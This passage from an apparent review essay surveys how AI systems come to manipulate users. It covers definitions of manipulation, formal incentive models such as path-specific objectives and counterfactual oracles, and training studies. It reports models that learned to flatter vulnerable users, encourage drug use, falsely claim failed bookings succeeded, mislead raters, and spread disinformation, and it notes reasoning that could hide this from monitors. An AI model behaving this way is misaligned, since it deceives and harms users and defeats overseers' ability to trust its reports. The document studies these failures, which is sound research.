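Many of these definitions require an intention, and it is unclear whether an AI has intentions. Even people may manipulate others without consciously intending to. Kate Manne describes a woman who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and she seems to be manipulating them, although she never consciously meant to.

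Noggle sets out several options for AI. One could drop intention from the definition of manipulation, or keep it and conclude that software never manipulates anyone. One could also say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care to prevent it. Klenk's account offers another option because it depends on how a system selects what it says. An engineer can determine this for the meditation app by reading the ranking rule. It is harder to determine for a large language model, but the question is still about training and behaviour. The pressure account and the objective version of the trickery account can also apply without any claim about the system's mind. Renzo's account does need such a claim, since it requires the manipulator to interfere on purpose.

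Carroll and colleagues considered manipulation that an AI system's designers never intended, and found that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of the system's actions, their effects and the reward, and look for a path that runs through a person's state of mind. If the company trained the meditation assistant on how many customers it kept, there is such a path:

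reply → sadness → subscription kept → reward.

Such a path doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never learn to use it. Manipulation can also occur without one, since a model trained on novels and internet posts can copy the manipulative talk in them without gaining any reward for its effect on the user.

Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether the system's behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how an action will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about consciousness and doesn't excuse the designers. Kenton and colleagues roughly define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects, which suggests one possible test. An engineer could simulate customers who stay when the assistant mentions new features and leave when it mentions their grief, then retrain the assistant on them. If it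 switched to features, that would suggest that it had pursued retention all along. If it went on mentioning dead parents, the sad messages would look more like a habit. Researchers have not agreed on a test, or on how much planning counts as intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change him. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, a person who is aware of the influence has been persuaded if he accepts it and coerced if he doesn't. The nagged parents are hard to place in this scheme, because they know what is happening and resent it but could still refuse. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them tends to make them say yes.

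Judging whether manipulation harmed someone means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The man is £12 a month worse off than if the app had cancelled his subscription, but perhaps he would then have slept badly and signed up again at a higher price. Choosing the comparison is partly a value judgement. Manipulation can also do good. In Noggle's example, a man uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, though helping her honestly would have been better.

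Dropping harm from the definition altogether makes it too broad. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a program for choosing mathematics exercises is supposed to change what its pupils believe, and the pupils may have asked it to.

Later work has mostly kept some of the four features and dropped or loosened others, and researchers have not converged on a definition since 2023. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for terms in the European Union's AI law, relies on incentives, intent and covertness. It says that more covertness usually means more manipulation, but that covertness is a proxy and can mislead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and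 treats deception as a special case. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists features such as a hidden aim, exploitation of weaknesses and tailoring to the individual, but does not require all of them, much like Cohen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often define manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding, and that it is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence.

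### Which changes of values are legitimate?

The man with the app made at most one bad decision. The value corruption that Dai feared is harder to judge, because a person whose values have changed would assess the change by her new values.

In *1. Premise one*, part of a series of posts on value change, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that human values can change. The central claim of *The Value Change Problem* is that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that protected its users from every change would stop them from learning to care about anything new.

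For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Unlike Elsa, Daniel chose the process and could have stopped or changed course at any time. A recommendation algorithm feeds Finley jazz videos until Finley becomes obsessed. This case falls somewhere between the other two, since Finley never set out to change and commercial incentives shaped the videos, but the algorithm used nothing as severe as the cult's methods.

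One reader objected that some worthwhile changes are like crossing a hanging bridge, where it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann accepts that her criterion would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, and describes it as a starting point. The criterion also needs a demanding sense of "could have stopped", because Elsa's cult might leave its doors unlocked once nobody inside wants to go.

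The philosopher L. A. Paul has shown why asking people for their consent first, though simpler, is a weaker approach than it looks. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers someone the chance to become a vampire. She can't know what it is like until she is one, and she doesn't know what she will care about afterwards. Her vampire friends all recommend it, but the bite may have altered what they want. Paul argues that having a first child can be similar, because someone who decides by imagining life as a parent is relying on something she can't yet know.

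Paul's critics think that people can know more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling provides some evidence about parenthood. Others imagine a mystery box. Nobody can describe what is inside, but everyone enjoys looking into it, so it seems reasonable to look. These replies show that consent has some value, but they help least when the change is most radical or when the people who recommend it have been changed by it.

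Many changes also happen too gradually for there to be a clear moment to consent. One dinner together doesn't transform a couple, but after decades they may have become different people. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening agrees to each conversation without agreeing to the combined effect of a thousand of them. And if prior consent were essential, almost nobody's values would be legitimate, because children don't agree to their upbringing.

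Later approval is no better as a test. Elsa loves jazz now and may well be grateful to the cult. The more thoroughly a process changes someone's values, the less likely they are to complain, so the test favours the most effective manipulators. Disapproval is also unreliable, because a person's earlier and later selves are not neutral judges of each other. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and who tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The rich man he becomes might dismiss this as youthful nonsense.

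Combining the two tests helps a little. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This would identify someone who got hooked and regretted it. But if Elsa had joined the cult willingly and was grateful later, neither test would flag her case.

Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In a much simplified version, a woman rates her current life at 6 and a very different life at 2, but if she chose the different life she would come to rate it at 9. If her future self gets a weight of *w* and her present self the rest, the new life scores

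2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 2 + 7*w*.

This beats 6 if *w* is more than about 0.57. If a cult could make her devoted enough to rate the new life at 20, the new life would win whenever *w* was more than about 0.22. More intense indoctrination therefore makes the change look better, unless the method discounts values that someone else has implanted. Discounting them requires a way to tell which changes are legitimate. Paul's own objection is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the problem is how to choose a future as her own.

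### What each study counts

Researchers who want to measure manipulation can't wait for philosophers to agree, so each study chooses something it can count.

Some tests count manipulative tactics. *CogManip* (2026), a set of test conversations, has rules for identifying 15 tactics, and some of these rules compare a model's written-out reasoning with what it tells the user. A reply counts as fabrication if it cites specific false figures and the reasoning contains no solid evidence. This method can detect attempted manipulation even when it fails. But the fabrication rule also covers unverified conclusions stated with certainty, which may only be overconfidence, and the comparison is informative only if the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its words. The meditation assistant's two true statements would not count as fabrication, although they might count as another tactic on the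 list.

Other studies measure changes in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and measures its effect by how much the user's beliefs shift. The size of the shift does not show what caused it, because good reasons change beliefs too, so researchers need to compare it with the shift produced by an assistant that has no hidden aim. Measuring beliefs may also miss manipulation by pressure. The man with the app might still believe that the subscription is poor value but keep paying because he feels guilty.

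The choice can greatly change how much manipulation is measured. Suppose that 1,000 people try to cancel the meditation app, and the assistant uses a sad memory on 800 of them. In total, 300 stay, compared with 200 in a similar group of 1,000 who see only a cancel button. A month later, 60 of those who stayed wish they had left. A study of tactics would report a rate of 80%, an experiment on decisions would report an effect of 10 percentage points, and a survey of regret would report 6%. If the company then trained the assistant to lower the first figure, the assistant might learn to make people sad in a way that isn't on the list of tactics.

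## Formal models of manipulation and moral hazard

The assistant in the meditation app made customers sad because its score depended on how they reacted to its messages. Yudkowsky argued more generally in *User manipulation* that any AI has a reason to influence people if reaching its goal involves dealing with them, unless its designers specifically prevent it. Arbital's *User maximization* warns anyone who writes an AI's objective that telling the AI to maximise a quantity that depends on the user's response amounts to telling it to optimise the user.

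Suppose a household assistant has the objective of carrying out as many of its user's instructions as possible. It succeeds with 95% of grocery orders and 60% of wedding plans, and she asks for each equally often, so its overall success rate is 77.5%. The designers hope that it will get better at weddings. But its success rate is

Σ Pr(she gives instruction *i*) × Pr(the assistant carries out *i*),

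and its behaviour can affect both factors. If it makes wedding planning so tedious that nine in ten of her requests are for groceries, its success rate rises to 91.5%, although it has become no better at anything. The incentive would disappear if the designers could treat her instructions as fixed. They can't do that when the score is her own rating of the answer, because the rating is her response.

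Formal models like this one show what an AI or a person stands to gain from bad behaviour, not how often the behaviour occurs.

### The path through the user's state

The chain that led from the meditation assistant's reply through sadness to its reward belongs to what researchers call a causal influence diagram. The simplest one for a chatbot has three variables and two routes from the answer to the score:

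answer → rating

answer → user's state → rating

An answer can earn a high rating by being useful. It can also earn one by changing the user's mood, beliefs or preferences, for instance by making her feel admired.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined when an AI has an incentive to control a variable such as the user's state. Roughly, the incentive exists if the AI's decision would still change its expected score when the decision could affect the score only through that variable. They proved that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the score through the variable. An incentive that the diagram allows exists for some numbers that fit the diagram, but may be absent for others. They also note that the diagrams can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws one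 must already know what causes what.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may learn to show posts that stir up strong emotions, since emotional users could be easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. However, the separate model has to describe the user as she was before the system influenced her. If its training data came from people who had already read many inflammatory posts, its predictions would reflect that influence.

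Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised this kind of solution. They call a part of the world "delicate" if people find it hard to say what it should be like and it is easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers who can't write down which beliefs a user ought to have may still be able to remove the AI's reason to change them.

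To do this, they choose a default action, such as a plain factual answer, and estimate what the user's state would be after it. They then score every other answer as if it had left her in that state. If *a* is an answer, *Z*(*a*) the user's state after it, and *d* the default answer, ordinary training maximises the expected value of

rating(*a*, *Z*(*a*)),

whereas a path-specific objective maximises the expected value of

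rating(*a*, *Z*(*d*)).

The answer still affects the rating directly, but its effect on the user no longer counts.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the robot's calculation treats the person as still on the path whatever the robot does, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, and the objective gives it no reason to stop and help.

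The robot gives up nine-tenths of its reward, as its designers intended, but a company might not accept a similar loss. The method also needs a causal diagram, a sensible default action and at least a partial measurement of the delicate state, and beliefs and moods are difficult to measure. Someone also has to make the moral decision about which states are delicate. When effects build up over several steps, experiments can't determine the quantity the AI is supposed to maximise, so designers have to rely on simulation or extra assumptions.

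Even a perfect implementation only removes the AI's incentive to influence people, and the AI may still influence them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user, all of whom grew more interested in whatever they saw. Their objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think this might hold for political beliefs, because people already face pressure from many directions. It seems less likely to hold for someone who discusses politics mainly with one chatbot.

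### Flattering two users in a hundred

A chatbot can have a strong incentive to manipulate a few users and none to manipulate the rest. Suppose all users rate honest answers 7 out of 10. Most see through flattery and rate it 6, but 2% are vulnerable to it and rate it 10. The chatbot could follow three strategies.

| Strategy | Rating from ordinary users (98%) | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
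|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty with everyone | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Flattery for everyone | 6 | 10 | 6.08 |
| Flattery for the vulnerable only | 7 | 10 | 7.06 |

Training that maximises the average rating favours the third strategy if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. But a developer who compared only the first two might conclude that user ratings discourage flattery, because flattering everyone does badly.

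It doesn't have to tell them apart very well. Flattery raises the expected rating from any user whose chance of being vulnerable is above 25%, since

10 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.75 = 7.

A clue raises the chance that a user is vulnerable from 2% to more than 25% if it is a little over 16 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A remark to the chatbot such as "you're the only one who understands me" might be enough. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models that learned to pick out a vulnerable 2% of simulated users from such clues.

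The average rating would hardly reveal the problem, because it rises by 0.06, which looks like a slight improvement. 98% of users notice nothing because the chatbot treats them honestly. With a million users, the chatbot would be flattering 20,000 people, who would be the most satisfied customers. The company could break the ratings down by group only if it already knew which users were vulnerable.

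A path-specific objective might solve this problem. Suppose the vulnerable users give a flattering answer a 10 only because it lifts their mood, and would otherwise give it a 6. With their mood held at its default, the chatbot compares a 6 for flattery with a 7 for honesty and chooses honesty, which lowers the average rating by 0.06. But if the designers had left mood out of the diagram, the 10 would count as a direct reward for a good answer, and the chatbot would keep flattering.

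### Preferences that an AI can change

The flattered users' ratings might change back the next day. When an AI has a longer-lasting effect on what someone wants, it is harder to say whose judgement its training should use.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models AI systems that can influence the people who evaluate their actions. In the usual mathematics of AI training, a fixed reward function scores each action. In this model, the scores depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an action can change that state as well as the outside world. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, so someone has to decide which scores count.

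In a hypothetical example, a man asks an AI for football news once a week for two weeks. It can send match reports or betting tips. At first he values a report at 5 and a tip at 1. If he gets tips in the first week, he acquires a taste for gambling and from then on values a report at 2 and a tip at 10.

| Whose preferences judge | Reports in both weeks | Tips in both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| His original preferences judge both weeks | 10 | 2 |
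| His preferences in each week judge that week | 10 | 11 |
| His final preferences judge both weeks | 10 | 20 |

The AI should leave him alone if we judge both weeks by his original preferences. If we judge each week by his preferences during that week, the tips are slightly better, because he loses 4 in the first week and gains 5 in the second. If we judge both weeks by his final preferences, the tips are much better, because by then he is a gambler who is pleased with both weeks.

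Both kinds of judgement that favour the tips resemble methods already in use. A recommender that counts clicks as they happen uses people's preferences at the time of each click. Carroll and colleagues think the standard training of chatbots on human feedback is closer to using final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their preferences.

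In their example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self scores the first dose of conspiracy content at −100, but the new Bob scores each further dose at +100. Under the preferences he has at each step, his total score becomes positive at the third. They also proved a more general result for simple cases in which a change of preferences is permanent. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. An initial loss, however large, only delays the point at which the total score is higher with the change than without it.

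Giving authority to the original preferences is less appealing if the same numbers describe piano lessons instead of betting tips. If the man dislikes the first lesson but later comes to love playing, many people would say that his later self is the better judge. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples and conclude that the mathematical structure may not contain enough information to settle which preferences should count. In Ammann's terms, the table doesn't record whether the change was legitimate.

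Acting on a user's original preferences can cause other problems too. A therapy chatbot that acts on what its user wanted on the first day may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would have come to question. An AI can even make someone lose the preferences it acts on. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that acts on this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he then hates, and keeps him there because his original self would have approved.

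Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in each. An AI that considers only its next action can't carry out long schemes, but it may choose clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. Using the preferences a person would have developed without the AI prevents some kinds of lock-in, but it also means not helping the person develop better ones. Picking one set of preferences as correct requires somebody to choose it. The most careful objective allows an action plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rules out the tips in the football example, and also the piano lessons, which have the same numbers. In several of their examples, an AI that follows this rule can do nothing.

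They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This optimism is reasonable for friends and teachers, because their influence is usually limited and many other people can correct them. Neither check applies to an AI that optimises one of these objectives with great skill.

### Answers that make themselves true

Rewarding an AI for accuracy instead of approval removes the direct reward for flattery, but it may not avoid these problems, because publishing a prediction can change the outcome being predicted.

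Forecasters are often scored with a "proper scoring rule", a formula that gives the best expected score to someone who reports exactly what she believes. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when it does. In one example, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers consult it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The example uses a formula for the readers' reaction under which three forecasts would be exactly right. If the AI announces 10%, the chance of a run is 10%, and the same is true of 60% and 90%.

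A common proper rule, the quadratic rule, gives a forecast *p* the score

2 × (the probability it gave to what happened) − *p*² − (1 − *p*)².

The accurate forecast of 60% then earns 0.52 on average, while 10% and 90% each earn 0.82, because scoring rules reward justified confidence. An AI that cares only about its score therefore has no reason to prefer the calm forecast to the alarming one. Its best option is to announce that a run is certain, which raises the true chance to 94.6% and its average score to 0.89. This slightly exaggerates the risk and probably brings down the bank, even though the AI could have honestly forecast 10%. The logarithmic rule, which is also popular, favours predicting a run too, with a forecast of about 97%.

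Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the problem in this bank example is widespread. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never matches what the forecaster believes after making it. For questions with two possible answers, they found scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. No such rules exist for three or more answers. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a two-answer model with audits.

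Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the influence itself. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. After it produces an answer, a random device usually shuts it down with no reward, and only then do people see the answer. Occasionally the device hides the answer instead. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, compares it with the answer and gives the reward. The oracle can therefore earn something only when nobody has read its answer, so persuading, frightening or bribing its readers gains it nothing. If *F* is the quantity in question and *E* the event that the device hides the answer, its best answer is

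E(*F* | *E*),

the expected value of *F* in a world without the answer.

One test of the counterfactual oracle used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors reacted to any prediction they saw, so that a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 without a prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and the investors' reaction changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on the actual result could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but its prediction would have raised the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to inflate its predictions, but they become inaccurate once investors react to them.

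This may be an advantage for warnings. Someone who asks what could go wrong with a dam wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so she can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point and proposes a variant in which the hidden answers occur only in the imaginary world the AI uses for planning. The original version is less useful to an investor who needs to know next year's actual profit.

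The design also needs questions that a machine can score without human help. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. When an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then base its prediction on their reading the second one's reply. The most serious limit is that the counterfactual oracle is suited to making predictions but not to giving advice, because no automatic system can wait a few months and then measure whether a woman should have taken a job in another city.

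An AI could still help with such a choice by predicting what would follow from each option and leaving the decision to the user. This creates a further opportunity for manipulation, as Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains with numbers from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a patient can choose between an operation that works half the time and a drug that works a quarter of the time. The AI earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens, so a less negative score is better. If it is honest, she chooses the operation and it expects

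0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If it claims that the operation works only 20% of the time, she takes the drug, and it expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The AI gains by steering the patient to the drug, which is the worse treatment, because the drug's failure is easier to predict than the outcome of the operation. Nobody discovers the lie, because the patient never has the operation.

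Hudson proposes asking two AI systems and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the other. Steering the patient towards a more predictable treatment then makes both systems more accurate by the same amount, so neither gains. If one understates the operation's chance of success, the other can give the true probability, persuade her to have it, and score higher once the result is known. Neither system has to know what the patient values, an advantage over objectives that require her preferences in advance. But Hudson's main proofs assume that both systems know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model that share a mistaken belief about the operation would have no incentive to correct each other.

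### What delegation does to a lie

In these models, the designers want good behaviour but have chosen the wrong objective. People may also know that an act is wrong but find it easier to have an AI do it than to do it themselves.

A simple model of the moral hazard of delegation has three parts. Someone considering a lie weighs what it would gain her against her own discomfort and the penalty she expects:

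payoff = gain − moral cost − (chance of detection × fine).

The woman selling her house could tell a buyer that the damp cellar is dry. The lie would gain her 10, but the guilt of saying it to the buyer's face would reduce her payoff by 8, in the same units. She has a 10% chance of being found out and fined 30, so the expected penalty is 3. Her payoff from lying would be 10 − 8 − 3 = −1, so she tells the truth.

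Now she asks an AI to write the advertisement and tells it to make the house sound as attractive as possible. She suspects it will call the cellar dry, but because she doesn't have to write the words herself, the moral cost falls to 3. Her payoff becomes 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. She now gains from the lie, even though the buyer ends up with the same damp cellar and the law hasn't changed.

To deter her, the chance of detection has to exceed

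(gain − moral cost) / fine.

When she had to lie in person, the chance of detection needed to deter her was 2/30, or about 7%, so the existing 10% was enough. With the AI, it is 7/30, or just over 23%. If the authorities can't detect more lies, they would have to raise the fine from 30 to more than 70. Guilt had provided much of the deterrence at no public expense, and inspectors and courts now have to replace it.

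The size of the effect depends on how many people are only narrowly deterred from lying. If lying in person would feel as bad to most sellers as losing 40, and delegation reduced that in the same proportion, to 15, they would stay honest. If most resemble the woman, delegation could turn a generally honest market into a dishonest one. Only experiments that measure cheating with and without an AI can show which case is closer to the truth.

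Detection is difficult because the buyer sees the advertisement but not the instruction behind it. Insurers face the same problem of hidden action, which Bengt Holmström analyzed in 1979. An employer that can observe results but not effort has to tie pay to results to encourage effort. But results also depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk needs compensation for bearing it. Together, the employer and the worker therefore generally do worse than if effort were visible. Holmström also showed that any additional signal can improve the contract if it reveals something about effort that the result does not.

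The financial adviser who has an AI draft pension plans shows why such signals are valuable. Suppose that checking a plan takes effort he values at £100 and raises the chance that the plan proves sound from 90% to 95%. A bonus for sound plans must be at least £2,000 to make checking worthwhile, because checking raises his chance of getting it by only five percentage points. Now suppose that his firm's software records corrections to the draft, and that these appear 90% of the time if he checks and 20% of the time if he doesn't. A bonus of about £143 for recorded corrections is then enough. But he could make pointless corrections, and the signal would lose much of its value.

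Delegating to an AI can leave better evidence than delegating to a colleague, because the system can store every instruction. But an honest seller might also ask for the house to sound attractive, as the woman did. A vague instruction like hers eases her conscience and also lowers the chance of detection, because an investigator can learn very little from it.

### Two keys

Fines and bonuses work only if someone can apply them. It may be impossible to do this to the people who direct a very powerful AI, so the usual proposal is to prevent any one person from using it alone.

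Suppose that two people hold keys to such a system, and that each would yield to a temptation to misuse it with probability 10%. If either key is enough, misuse happens unless both resist, so its probability is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

If the system needs both keys and the two people decide independently, the probability is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Adding an overseer to one person can therefore nearly double the risk if the overseer gets a separate power to act, or reduce it to a tenth if the overseer gets only a veto.

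Arbital reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Giving a body the power to direct the AI against the programmers' wishes transfers the moral hazard to people who may be even less trustworthy, so a task should go ahead only if both sides agree to it. The agreement has to be necessary in practice. If the overseers could rebuild the technology in a month so that it obeyed only them, they wouldn't need the programmers' key. The probability of misuse would then be at least 10%, the chance that the overseers yield.

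The figure of 1% also depends on independence, which is hard to achieve. The two keyholders may be a chief executive and a director who own shares in the same company, or officials who want the same party to win an election. Suppose that in one situation out of ten, misuse would benefit both of them greatly, and each yields with probability 82%. In the other nine, neither has much to gain and each yields with probability 2%. Each person still yields 10% of the time overall, so their individual records look the same as before. But the chance that both yield is

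0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8%.

A third keyholder with the same interests would lower this only to 5.5%, whereas a third independent keyholder would have lowered the original 1% to 0.1%. One overseer who would lose from the misuse protects against it better than several who would share in the gains.

Keyholders can also influence each other. If they are independent at first, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them is tempted. If that person persuades the other half the time, the total probability of misuse is 1% + 9% = 10%, the same as with one key. The tempted keyholder may have help from a persuasive AI, so manipulation and moral hazard can make each other worse.

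Vetoes also block some good requests. If each keyholder wrongly refuses 10% of good requests, two independent keyholders let 81% through, and five let through only 59%. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to reduce the number of keys or to let staff bypass them in urgent cases.

Even under a good arrangement, the risk that people will misuse their power over an AI grows with time. If each temptation carries a 1% chance of misuse, the chance of at least one misuse over 50 independent temptations is about 39%. Arbital mentions the length of people's exposure to such power as one reason to eventually want an AI that no human commands, directed by something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. It also advises against building the first advanced AI this way, because the safety problems are far harder. Until someone solves them, people stay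 in control, and each year brings them more temptations to misuse that power.

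## Training experiments in which models learned to manipulate

Formal models show what an AI could gain by manipulating people, but an AI might never learn to do so in training. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on rewards that people's weaknesses can distort, and recorded what the models learned. Other language models usually play the users, because repeatedly releasing a manipulative model to real people would be expensive and, in some settings, unethical.

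### Rewards from users

Williams and colleagues found in an experiment that a model could pick out a vulnerable 2% of users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. Simulated users rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

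In the four experimental settings, users asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something risky, asked about politics, or told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful. Before training, the model behaved well apart from some of its advice about risks. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users to take drugs, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreeing with extreme political views. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when they were told about it.

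The researchers also let one therapy model write out private reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though the training had not involved any such reasoning. The reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its answers, but a company that monitored it for signs of bad intent would mostly have read expressions of concern for the user.

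The study's main weakness is that its users were designed to be exploitable. In the therapy setting, the vulnerable ones had instructions to reward encouragement. In the setting about risks, users who took the harmful option then enjoyed it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are. The pattern also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion. A milder real case is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses as its example of extreme sycophancy.

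### Rewards from raters

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid workers. A model generally has no information about the worker who will rate its answer, so it can't target gullible individuals, but it might learn what fools raters in general.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real evaluators. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings.) They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version of its reward imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. The programming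 model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the researchers had noticed that human evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were correct hardly more often. The evaluators accepted far more wrong answers than before.

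| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, to support its wrong answers. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

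These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages off so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that gave the reward never saw the passage. Since a model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, it can raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

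Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the other two versions or the tests with people, so nobody knows whether evaluators would still have accepted more wrong answers. The code for the programming task had a similar fault, which cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

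Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges often lack the full facts. People judging personal advice often do lack them, but a developer would normally try to give the model and its judge enough information to tell right from wrong. The study is therefore better evidence about training where both lack the facts than about training in general. Carroll also co-led the thumbs-up experiment. He and his co-authors accept that human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but they doubt that this study shows how often it happens when paid raters provide the feedback.

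### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who chose between two versions of each text. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning version, and the other also taught them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked texts the models wrote before and after training for false or harmful content.

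The models generally became more persuasive and less honest, despite instructions to be truthful. In the most striking result, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against posts from its untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose by 188.6%. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the source article gave it as at least 78.

That percentage is large because the base is small. The share rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, about three more posts in every hundred. The sales results are weaker. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation by only 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated checks by GPT-4o. The 14% rise, from the other method, was from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more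 pitches in every thousand. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any more, so the extra falsehoods did not necessarily cause the sales gains.

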